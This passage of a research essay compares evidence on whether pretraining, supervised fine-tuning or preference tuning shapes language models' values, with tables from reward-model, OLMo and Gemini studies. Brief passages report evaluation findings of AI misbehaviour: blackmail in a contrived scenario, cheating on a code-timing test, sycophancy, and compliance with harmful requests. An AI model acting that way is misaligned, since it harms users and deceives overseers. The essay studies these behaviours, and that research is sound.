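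The ten models also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion, so this comparison alone cannot show that the base model is responsible. The researchers needed to find the same difference earlier in training and then reproduce it under controlled conditions.

### Back to the pretrained models

They first tested the language models themselves, measuring the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to each of 82 nouns as an answer. Each noun is a single token in both vocabularies. The instruction-tuned and pretrained versions both showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The pretrained versions had not been through either company's post-training, so their results are the most direct evidence in the study that the difference begins in pretraining,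 although they come from one small model in each family.

The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward, using the log ratio from the derivation of DPO. Under mild conditions, the formula works even if neither model was trained from the other. With Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the tuned one, it gives the reward that would make Gemma answer as Llama does. An answer has a high implicit reward if Llama gives it a much higher probability than Gemma does.

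In practice, the raw ratio picks out junk. Suppose that a meaningless token has a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama. The logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9. If "Freedom" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the logarithm is only 1.6, though this difference is one that users would notice. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama:

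$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

In the example, "Freedom" now scores 0.48 and the junk token scores almost zero. To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then used the score to compare the copy with the original, and it recovered the words they had planted.

For the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, "Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. The search was not restricted to words about values, so this contrast is among the largest differences between the two models' answers to the question. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a tuned Llama 3 model with a tuned Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap was mostly wider for larger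 models.

One can write the difference between almost any two models as a log ratio, so calling that ratio a reward adds no evidence about where the difference came from. All 21 pairings also used instruction-tuned models, whose answers reflect Meta's and Google's post-training as well as their pretraining. The results from the larger models therefore show that the difference is widespread, but not that it existed before post-training.

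### How much preference data closes the gap

For the controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B with the same settings and preference data, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. In the run on the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" more highly, and the Llama-based model did the same for communion words such as "families". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but the gap remained.

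The researchers then varied the source and the amount of data. The source made little difference, but the amount did:

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower, still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Largely closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | Over 630,000 (mixed sources) | Open |

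The Qwen-based model favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the others did not shrink on the Skywork data. The models in the last row come from Rui Yang and others, who used a different method. They kept the part of the network that produces text and added a term to the training objective to preserve the model's ability to write. This may also have preserved its leanings, so the last row is not proof that the gap would remain after training on 630,000 ordinary comparisons. In their own runs, Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. This could also keep a reward model closer to its starting point than full training would.

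The threshold of roughly 100,000 pairs supports the pretraining view less than it may seem to, because the rankings behind InstructGPT yield somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Many of those pairs overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of separate comparisons. Still, a company with a large preference dataset may be able to train away a difference like the one between Llama and Gemma.

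Where the gap survives, a base model can influence an assistant trained with RLHF both as the reference model and through the reward model. Suppose the preference data do not favour "Freedom" over "Love", but the reward model has inherited a score for "Freedom" that is 0.1 higher. With a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.1, full optimisation would multiply the odds of "Freedom" by about 2.7. If the language model came from the same family and already favoured "Freedom" by two to one, the odds would end at more than five to one. The KL penalty cannot correct this, because it keeps the model close to a starting point that already favours "Freedom". DPO has no separate reward model, so the base model can influence the assistant only as the reference model. A developer who uses a reward model from another family brings in that family's leanings.

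This is still a calculation, because Christian and colleagues did not train assistants with their reward models to see whether the assistants' values differed. One-word answers are also a narrow test. The 2025 study found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several tokens, but only for the same kind of question. A reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might show no corresponding preference between two full answers about parental leave.

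### Honesty against kindness

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whole language models on a more natural problem. A friend has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The person answering has privately rated it from one to five stars and must choose a reply from four descriptions and their negations. Calling a one-star cake "not amazing" is kinder than the plain truth and still conveys some of it.

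Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of how people make this choice. It assumes that a speaker weighs three goals. The informational goal is to let the listener work out the true rating. The social goal is to make the listener feel good, which here means leading them to believe in a high rating. The presentational goal is to come across as a person with a certain balance of honesty and kindness. For a true rating $s$, the probability of a reply $u$ is

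$$P(u\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

Each $U$ measures how well the reply serves one goal, each $\omega$ is the weight of that goal, and $\alpha$ sets how strictly the speaker picks the best reply. The parameter $\phi$ describes the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. Researchers collect many replies and estimate the weights that best explain them. The estimate of $\phi$ was 0.49 for people told to be informative and 0.37 for people told to be kind.

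Murthy and colleagues used this method to compare three possible influences on a model's values. They started from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained each on two preference datasets: UltraFeedback, which consists of AI judgements that stress instruction-following and truthfulness, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which consists of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. And they used two algorithms, DPO and PPO. That makes eight combinations, each with one pass of SFT on the preferred answers followed by one pass of preference tuning. The researchers estimated the weights at regular checkpoints and published them as curves, so the results are mostly directions:

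| Comparison | Informational weight | Social weight | Presentational weight | Projected balance ($\phi$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen against Llama | Higher | Generally somewhat lower | Lower | Almost 1 under DPO, where Llama is more balanced |
| UltraFeedback against HH-RLHF | Higher | Lower, most clearly under DPO | No consistent difference reported | No consistent difference reported |
| PPO against DPO | Similar | Similar | Similar | About 0.7 in all four PPO runs |

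The weights moved most in the first quarter of training. After that, the curves for Qwen and Llama stayed apart even when both models were trained on the same data with the same algorithm. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of base model and its pretraining data may have an outsized effect, and that the feedback dataset changes a model's trajectory without making different models converge. The datasets' effects were still in the direction their contents would suggest. UltraFeedback made both models more informative, and HH-RLHF made both more attentive to feelings.

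The experiment's weakness is that both models had already been through their developers' post-training. The lasting difference between them could therefore come from Alibaba's and Meta's example answers and preference data as easily as from pretraining. The experiment shows that one pass of new training does not erase the effects of earlier training, but not which stage of that earlier training matters. However, it may also understate the differences between the models, because every run began with SFT on preferred answers from the same datasets, which may have made the models more alike before preference tuning started.

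The PPO result for $\phi$ may be connected to how reward models inherit values. All the PPO runs used ArmoRM, one of the six Llama-based reward models in Christian and colleagues' study. PPO pushed Qwen towards answers that a Llama-based model scored highly, and Qwen's $\phi$ ended close to Llama's. Under DPO, which uses no reward model, Qwen's $\phi$ stayed apart from Llama's. An inherited bias in ArmoRM would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between the algorithms, and ArmoRM had also been trained on parts of both datasets.

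### Swapping the fine-tuning data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) avoids the problem of the starting point by swapping fine-tuning data between models that have had no post-training. It studies cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment more favourably when its description mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. The researchers used two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and Google's T5 11B, whose released versions show different biases. They fine-tuned each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, three times with different random seeds. Models that share the source of the biases, whether that is pretraining or instruction data, should end up with similar biases.

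The researchers scored the models on 32 biases and compared the patterns. Models that shared pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data did. The random seed had a smaller effect. Versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned on two common datasets gave the same result.

This support for the pretraining view is unexpected, because the two base models showed hardly any bias on the measures the researchers used to choose them. One measure tests whether the believability of a conclusion affects a model's judgement of a valid argument. On a scale from −1 to 1, base OLMo scored 0.04 and base T5 −0.03, while their released, instruction-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias that becomes visible only when fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions properly. If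 so, a base model that scores near zero on a political test may still be disposed to move in a particular direction once fine-tuned.

However, a tendency to reason badly is different from a position on a contested question, and the experiment swapped only SFT data. The starting model also doesn't always matter most. When Liu, Xu and colleagues trained three base models on opinion surveys, how far each one exaggerated the majority view in its data depended more on the sequence of training methods than on the choice of model.

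### The politics of the training text

If pretraining sets political values, the text itself should lean the same way as the models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They had two language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Well over 90% were neutral, but among the rest the left was ahead in every dataset:

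| Dataset | Use | Left | Right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| OLMo 3 SFT data | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| OLMo 3 DPO data | Preference tuning | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

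The true ratios may be higher, because the classifiers missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones in a test against human labels. The researchers also counted documents from news outlets with a known lean, and about 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were left-leaning, so this count is weaker evidence than it appears.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, the environment, the welfare state, and law and order. For each issue, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total. RefinedWeb, for instance, has 839 documents in favour of more environmental protection and 217 against, which gives a score of 0.59. To score the models on the same issues, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites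 and collected 2,160 answers to each, using many different wordings.

The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.92 for base OLMo 3 and its pretraining data, and 0.91 for the same model and the midtraining data. It is 0.96 for the SFT model and the SFT data, and 0.93 for the DPO model and the DPO data. It is 0.88 for Falcon 2 but only 0.66 for Pythia, which is not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many unusable answers. Ceron and colleagues argue that pretraining establishes the match between data and model, since the correlation is already high for the base model and rises only slightly afterwards.

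Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Each correlation rests on eight points, and the 95% interval for base OLMo 3 and its pretraining data runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the rise to 0.96 could easily be chance. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If SFT made all of a model's stances four times as strong, their correlation with the data would stay the same. The OLMo 3 checkpoints take the same side on the issues but with different strength, and the base model takes no statistically clear side on two of the eight. The data would fit equally well if pretraining supplied a faint direction and SFT most of the strength. That would also fit the comparisons of released models, in which most base versions scored near the centre and the tuned versions clearly to the left.

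All the datasets also lean in similar directions, so a match between a model and its own training text cannot show which dataset the model's views came from. The four pretraining and midtraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. OLMo 3's pretraining data correlate at 0.92 with the base model and at 0.956 with RefinedWeb, so base OLMo 3 must correlate with RefinedWeb at 0.76 or more, even though it trained on a different dataset. The post-training data also lean the same way as the pretraining data on every issue. Ceron and colleagues describe the relationship between a model's views and its training data as an association, not a causal effect.

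In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared eight assistants' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the views in pretraining data. One case asks whether a state can ban religious gatherings during a pandemic. The researchers searched five large text collections for documents about each case and had a Llama model rate how far each document supported the Court's decision. They asked each assistant for its view 30 times per case. The views of two first-generation OLMo assistants correlated with those in Dolma, the collection they had trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. Most assistants' views showed no significant correlation with American public opinion.

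Xu and colleagues also searched the OLMo models' post-training data (Tulu for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference tuning) and found no significant link with the models' views. The pretraining view predicts this result, but Tulu had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases, and UltraFeedback for only 10. With ten cases, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so even a link as strong as the ones with Dolma would have gone undetected. The search would also miss any change in a model's general outlook that came from post-training examples on other subjects.

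The link with Dolma also extends beyond the OLMo models. Six of the eight assistants correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data are not public. Every assistant in the study had undergone some post-training, so the results do not establish how the base models would have answered.

### Changing the pretraining text

The direct test is to pretrain the same model on different text, give each version the same post-training, and compare the results. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design but rejected it as too expensive. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a version of it with models of 6.9 billion parameters to find out whether models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI. If much of that writing describes machines that deceive or harm people, a model might learn to do the same.

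The researchers used synthetic documents to vary how much of the pretraining text discussed AI systems that behave badly or well. More documents about badly behaved AI led to noticeably more misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct at odds with what developers intend. More documents about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the differences between the models but did not remove them. Because the researchers changed the text themselves, the study provides causal evidence, which correlations between corpora and models cannot. However, the study concerns how AI systems behave, and changing the mix of political writing might have a larger or smaller effect on answers about immigration or welfare.

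## The case that supervised fine-tuning sets the values

Researchers who credit supervised fine-tuning (SFT) agree with the pretraining camp that a base model can take almost any side of a contested question. They think the example answers used in SFT determine which side the assistant takes by default, and that preference tuning then changes the style of its answers more than their stance. The main evidence comes from *Value Drifts*, in which Bhatia and colleagues measured the stances of the same models at many points during SFT and preference tuning. They did not include pretraining in the comparison, so their results concern only which of the two later stages matters more.

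### Measuring stances during training

The questions come from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values written by people in 75 countries. Bhatia and colleagues had GPT-4o turn statements into questions, grouped the questions by meaning, and chose 11 topics on which people hold clearly different values, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty, religion and family life. GPT-4o then removed questions that did not allow several perspectives, and the researchers drew 50 at random for each topic to create V-PRISM, a test of 550 questions.

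At each checkpoint, GPT-4o labelled the model's 2,750 answers, five per question, as supportive, neutral or opposed. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to each label instead of only its first choice. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for about 93% of a further 25,000 answers.

The labels refer to the topic as named, so they have no fixed political direction. In American politics, support for abortion is a liberal position and support for the death penalty is a conservative one. A model whose support rises on every topic may simply have become more agreeable.

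Two measures summarise how a stance changes during a training stage. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a stance $s$ on one topic, from the start of the stage to its end:

$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start})$$

The three probabilities always add up to one, so the three drift magnitudes for a topic add up to zero, apart from rounding. The second measure, drift time, is the share of the stage that passes before the stance gets close to its most extreme value:

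$$\eta_s = \frac{n_s}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of steps until the probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest point it reaches. Suppose the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.40 to a peak of 0.78, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.86. If it first reaches 0.70 after 200 of 2,000 steps, the drift time is 0.1. Drift time is not very informative when a stance's probability hardly changes, because almost every point then lies within the interval.

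### SFT on WildChat and Alpaca

Bhatia and colleagues started from four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model separately on two public datasets, making three passes over the data. They used 255,751 English examples from WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They also used 46,801 examples from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. An older OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's tasks and answers, starting from 175 human-written examples. The makers of both datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions in general, not to teach particular values.

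Fine-tuning the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15, so the probability of an opposing answer must have fallen by about 0.16. The same contrast appeared on the other topics, with more neutral answers after WildChat and more supportive ones after Alpaca.

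The change under WildChat came early, with a drift time of 0.09. Training took about 6,000 steps (three passes over the data in batches of 128), and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so the model was close to its peak by roughly the first checkpoint. By then it had trained on about 64,000 conversations, more than the whole of Alpaca, so the change still took a substantial amount of data.

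Bhatia and colleagues tested whether the datasets could explain the difference by searching each one for examples close in meaning to the V-PRISM questions and having GPT-4o label their stances. In WildChat, 72.3% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Each dataset's most common stance was also the one that increased in the models trained on it.

Bhatia and colleagues trained the same base models on WildChat and Alpaca, which have different stance mixes. For the smaller Llama model, the two versions' shares of neutral answers on immigration differed by 0.37. Both versions had the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the gap. The gap also does not depend on how well the test measured the base model. This comparison is therefore better evidence about SFT than the correlations that Ceron and colleagues found for OLMo 3, whose datasets all lean the same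 way.

The experiment shows that the choice of SFT dataset can change a model's stances, but it is less clear which property of the data is responsible. WildChat is more than five times as large as Alpaca, its prompts come from real users, and a different model wrote its answers. WildChat's neutrality also comes partly from refusals, which made up 62% of a sample of its neutral examples. Alpaca's supportive answers may reflect a general tendency to agree, and Bhatia and colleagues connect them with earlier findings that synthetic instruction data are overly agreeable.

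### The same models after preference tuning

The researchers then continued training from the SFT models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and requires a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers. They conclude that preference tuning on such data causes "minimal to no value drift".

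For the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, their chart of stances on abortion does look nearly flat under all three algorithms and with both datasets. The figures they give for three topics after training on UltraFeedback are less uniform:

| Topic and stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Abortion, neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
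| Immigration, support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Immigration, neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Immigration, oppose | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.01 |
| Climate action, support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| Climate action, neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |
| Climate action, oppose | −0.01 | +0.10 | −0.03 |

The changes on climate action were too large to call "minimal", though the word fits PPO's effect on abortion. Support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, and SimPO changed support for immigration by 0.18. All three changes are larger than the 0.15 by which SFT on Alpaca raised support for immigration. If they count as minimal, Alpaca's effect should too, and then only one of the two SFT datasets strongly shaped the model's stance on immigration.

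Some of the smaller figures may be noise. Assuming the average support for each question has a standard deviation of 0.35, the margin of error for a topic with 50 questions is about ±0.10. A drift of 0.05 could therefore easily be chance, but one of 0.27 almost certainly is not. The neutral share also fell in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm, which is too regular a pattern for chance alone.

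This fall suggests that preference tuning partly reversed the effect of WildChat. The figures presumably describe the WildChat-trained Llama model, since the surrounding discussion is about it. SFT had raised that model's neutral share on immigration by 0.38, and preference tuning then lowered it by 0.10 under PPO, 0.12 under DPO and 0.17 under SimPO, or between a quarter and nearly a half of the original increase. One possible reason is that UltraFeedback rates answers for helpfulness and instruction-following, which could favour engaging with the question over declining it.

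Bhatia and colleagues also describe DPO as causing slightly more change than the other two algorithms. That holds for abortion, but SimPO changed the overall mix of stances most on immigration and climate action. The support rows show little of DPO's effect on those two topics, because most of the answers that stopped being neutral became opposed.

Most of the drift times are low, between 0.14 and 0.42, so whatever change took place usually came in the first half of training. This does not strengthen the case for "minimal" change either, because a large change can also come early, as WildChat's did.

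The training settings also favoured SFT. Its learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the model's parameters, was twice that of DPO and forty times that of PPO and SimPO. These rates are common for each method, so the comparison reflects what developers should expect from standard recipes, but it doesn't show how much preference tuning would change a model's values at a higher rate. WildChat also has more than four times as many training examples as either preference dataset has pairs.

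The figures still support a moderate version of the claim that SFT sets the values. SFT on WildChat produced the largest single shift on immigration, far larger than any from preference tuning. But the gap between the two stages' effects depends heavily on the SFT dataset, and preference tuning changed some stances enough for a user to notice.

### Comparisons in other models

Other work that measures models between stages mostly finds a large change during SFT, though findings differ on how much models change afterwards. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares models trained on SFT examples and preference pairs that several teams derived from normative frameworks. On the first team's 50 prompts, its SFT model won 64% of comparisons with the base model and lost 2%. Adding DPO made little difference. The resulting model won 12% of comparisons with the SFT model, lost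 10%, and tied most of the rest.

The second team's results allow a larger role for preference tuning. On 100 prompts from the other teams, its SFT model beat the base model by 65% to 12%, and adding DPO then beat SFT alone by 40% to 22%. The second margin is smaller but unlikely to be due to chance. The preference data evidently taught the model something that the SFT examples had not.

Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, are also divided. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures it across the training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, using questions from surveys of philosophers and language researchers and from a political typology. On most of its measures, scores changed more from the base model to the SFT model than from the SFT model to the DPO model. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*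 (2026) reports that one form of sycophancy more than doubled after DPO in the same OLMo model. *Where Do LLM Values Come From* finds significant changes in OLMo 3's values during both SFT and DPO.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters may not behave like the largest commercial ones. The best evidence on this comes from inside a company. In 2026, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and others at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them SFT on Gemini's own mixture of examples, with no later training. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had also gone through the remaining stages, including reinforcement learning. Their report, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, covers several kinds of test:

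- Alignment dilemmas, each in a single prompt. A second model judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it noticed that it was in a test.
- Harmful requests, and harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers measured unsafe answers to the first kind and needless refusals of the second.
- A programming task in which Gemini had to speed up a piece of code. A timing script that it could not edit measured the result, and the researchers counted how often it cheated.
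- A random sample of 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, which automatic raters checked for unwanted behaviour. The researchers warn that many of the raters' detections are probably false alarms.

The researchers plotted the scores with 95% confidence intervals and described those of the SFT-only and released models as "remarkably similar" across the tests. They had not expected this. The result on cheating is perhaps the most surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its score on a task, which can encourage shortcuts. Engels and his colleagues now see SFT as a good stage at which to change Gemini's behaviour. They caution against extending the finding to other model families and note that it may change in later versions of Gemini.

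These tests cover safety behaviour. A model's refusal of a dangerous request does not show whether it would support higher immigration or put loyalty above fairness. The dilemmas come closest to testing values because they ask the model to choose between courses of action, but they concern how an AI system should behave, not social or political questions. Bhatia and colleagues cite the Gemini result as a sign that their finding extends to safety. The two studies agree that SFT has a large influence, but they measured different things.

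The report's title also claims more than its result supports. The text credits pretraining and SFT together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects because both versions of each model share the same pretraining. One reader asked in the comments how the pretrained models score without SFT. Without that comparison, the similar scores show only that Gemini's later stages added little on these tests.

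Another commenter suggested that Google's safety training in the later stages might be weak. If so, the result would be more about Google's reinforcement learning than about SFT. Tülu 3's high safety scores after SFT somewhat support the view that the result applies to SFT in general, but they also reflect its developers' choice to put most of their safety prompts into that stage.

Experiments at OpenAI give a further reason not to generalise from Gemini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, and another copy on as many documents about systems that behave badly. Both then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training. The two copies ended with similar scores on most chat tests of alignment.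 On every chat test except one about blackmail, scores improved during reinforcement learning. The experiment varied a stage before SFT, so it does not directly contradict the Gemini result. But it shows that reinforcement learning can noticeably change how a model behaves on alignment tests, even when the training tasks have nothing to do with safety.

### Changing only the example answers

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, looks more closely at what in the SFT data affects the model. It examines three traits that Gemini 3 Flash showed after SFT: expressing distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. OLMo 3 showed none of these after its own SFT, though it may have been too weak to notice the opportunity for blackmail.

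The team trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data, each time with answers from a different source. One set was OLMo's original answers, which other open models had written. The others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Since only the answers changed, any difference between the results had to come from them.

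Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo's data. Across the other sources, the trained model's scores broadly followed those of the model that had written its examples. Distress, however, fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on where the answers came from. Gemini still showed more distress than OLMo after training on the same OLMo data. SFT answers can therefore determine some traits while pretraining continues to influence others in the same model.

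None of the three traits is a position on a contested question, and doubting the date is closer to a factual error than to a value. The result is still relevant because it shows how indirectly SFT can work. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date removed most of the date confusion, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. The 540 prompts that involved role-play had a similar influence on blackmail. The researchers suggest that when the obvious examples are missing, the model applies related behaviour it learned from the remaining answers.

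This makes it harder to explain a model's stances by counting the stances in its data. Bhatia and colleagues labelled only the examples that resembled their test questions, but answers on quite different subjects may also have pushed the model towards neutrality or support. Value-neutral SFT may have a similar problem. In their experiments on values from Anthropic's constitution, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues were concerned that existing SFT might already have shifted a model's values substantially, so they had a language model filter a sample of the Tülu 3 data. It removed every example relevant to any of 66 values, and they trained on 19,748 of the rest. The filter removes examples that are explicitly about values, but if stances spread as Gemini's traits did, the remaining answers could still teach the model some of those values.

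### Why SFT could have the larger effect

Part of the explanation is that SFT comes first. A base model has to learn to respond as an assistant, and whichever method teaches it this will probably change it a lot. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, preference tuning always followed SFT, so the effect of the method is mixed with the effect of the order. But order doesn't explain everything. Liu, Xu and colleagues used one round of SFT to give Llama 3.1 8B a strong partisan leaning. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced opinions could remove the leaning, while DPO on balanced opinions left most of it in place.

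SFT also changes the whole answer at once, including the opening words, which often determine whether the model will take a side. A model that learns to begin with a disclaimer about having no personal opinions will then give neutral answers on many subjects, without needing a separate example for each. Preference tuning has a narrower effect, since a pair in which both answers decline to take a side teaches the model little about whether to take one.

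The later stages start from the model that SFT produces. Li, Wu and colleagues show in *Select Before Use* that the choice of SFT checkpoint substantially affects the final model's performance. The starting point could also matter for values. In the earlier worked example, a small reward advantage raised support for immigration from 0.20 to 0.40. If SFT on mostly neutral answers had first reduced the 0.20 to 0.08, the same reward advantage would have raised it only to 0.19, and reaching 0.40 would have taken about twice the advantage.

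Some algorithms also stay close to their starting point because of where their training answers come from. PPO and GRPO learn from answers the current model writes, so they can strengthen only what it already produces sometimes. SFT can train the model on answers it would almost never give. In *RL's Razor* (2025), GRPO and a simpler reinforcement learning method matched the performance of SFT and SimPO on science questions with a much smaller KL divergence from the starting model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise found that small Llama and Qwen models shifted less under GRPO than under SFT and lost less performance on tasks outside the training data.

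Both studies measured performance on tasks, so applying their findings to values is an inference. It fits part of Bhatia and colleagues' results, in which PPO changed support less than SimPO on all three topics at the same learning rate. The argument does not extend to DPO and SimPO, which train on fixed pairs of responses that another model may have written.

A reference model also does not prevent large changes when the preference data favour one stance strongly enough. When Bhatia and colleagues built artificial pairs whose answers took opposite sides, DPO moved the models much further than it had on the standard datasets. SFT therefore dominated in their main experiment partly because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair rarely differ in the values they express.

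## The case that preference tuning changes values

Preference tuning can noticeably change a model's values even when nobody designed the preference data to do so. Most of the evidence comes from Olmo, because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases a checkpoint after every training stage. Researchers can give the same test to the base, SFT, DPO and final models to see at which stage the answers change. They can also retrain with one part of the recipe changed and compare the result with the official checkpoint. Ai2 describes how Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used Olmo in this way.

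Preference tuning can change a model's values even if SFT changes them too. In Olmo 3, both SFT and DPO change the model's values, and DPO partly reverses the effect of SFT. Anyone who tested only the SFT model would therefore misjudge the values of the released assistant.

### Value rankings at each stage

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct from pretraining to release. Conmy and Engels also worked on the Gemini study in which the stages after SFT added little.

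*Where Do LLM Values Come From*, a longer account of the work, describes the test as 43,960 queries that each force an implicit choice between two values from a list of 265, such as "playfulness & humor" or "mental health sensitivity". For every query, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample answers, ranging from strongly opposing each value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A language model compared Olmo's answer with these samples and scored it on both values. The value with the higher score won that match.

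Sun and colleagues then ranked the values by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these matches, with values in place of answers. The scores are purely relative, so they could all stay the same even if Olmo came to favour every value more strongly. A value can also drop in the ranking just because others rose.

Safety-related values ranked low in the base model because it tended to comply with harmful requests. Instruct SFT, whose data include explicit safety examples, raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness". DPO lowered them again, while values such as "goal orientation" and "luxury" rose. The released model gave safety little priority. The earlier SFT stage for long reasoning changed the ranking less than instruct SFT or DPO did, and reinforcement learning changed it least.

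Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had little effect because its rewards came only from programs that check answers. But a language model also graded chat answers in that stage, so this may not be the reason.

### Unsafe answers before and after DPO

A simpler test gives similar results for the 7-billion-parameter model. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent 12 Olmo 3 checkpoints harmful requests from two public collections, 436 from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request. The checkpoints include two pipelines that start from the same base model. Instruct models answer directly, and Think models write out a long chain of reasoning first.

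| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
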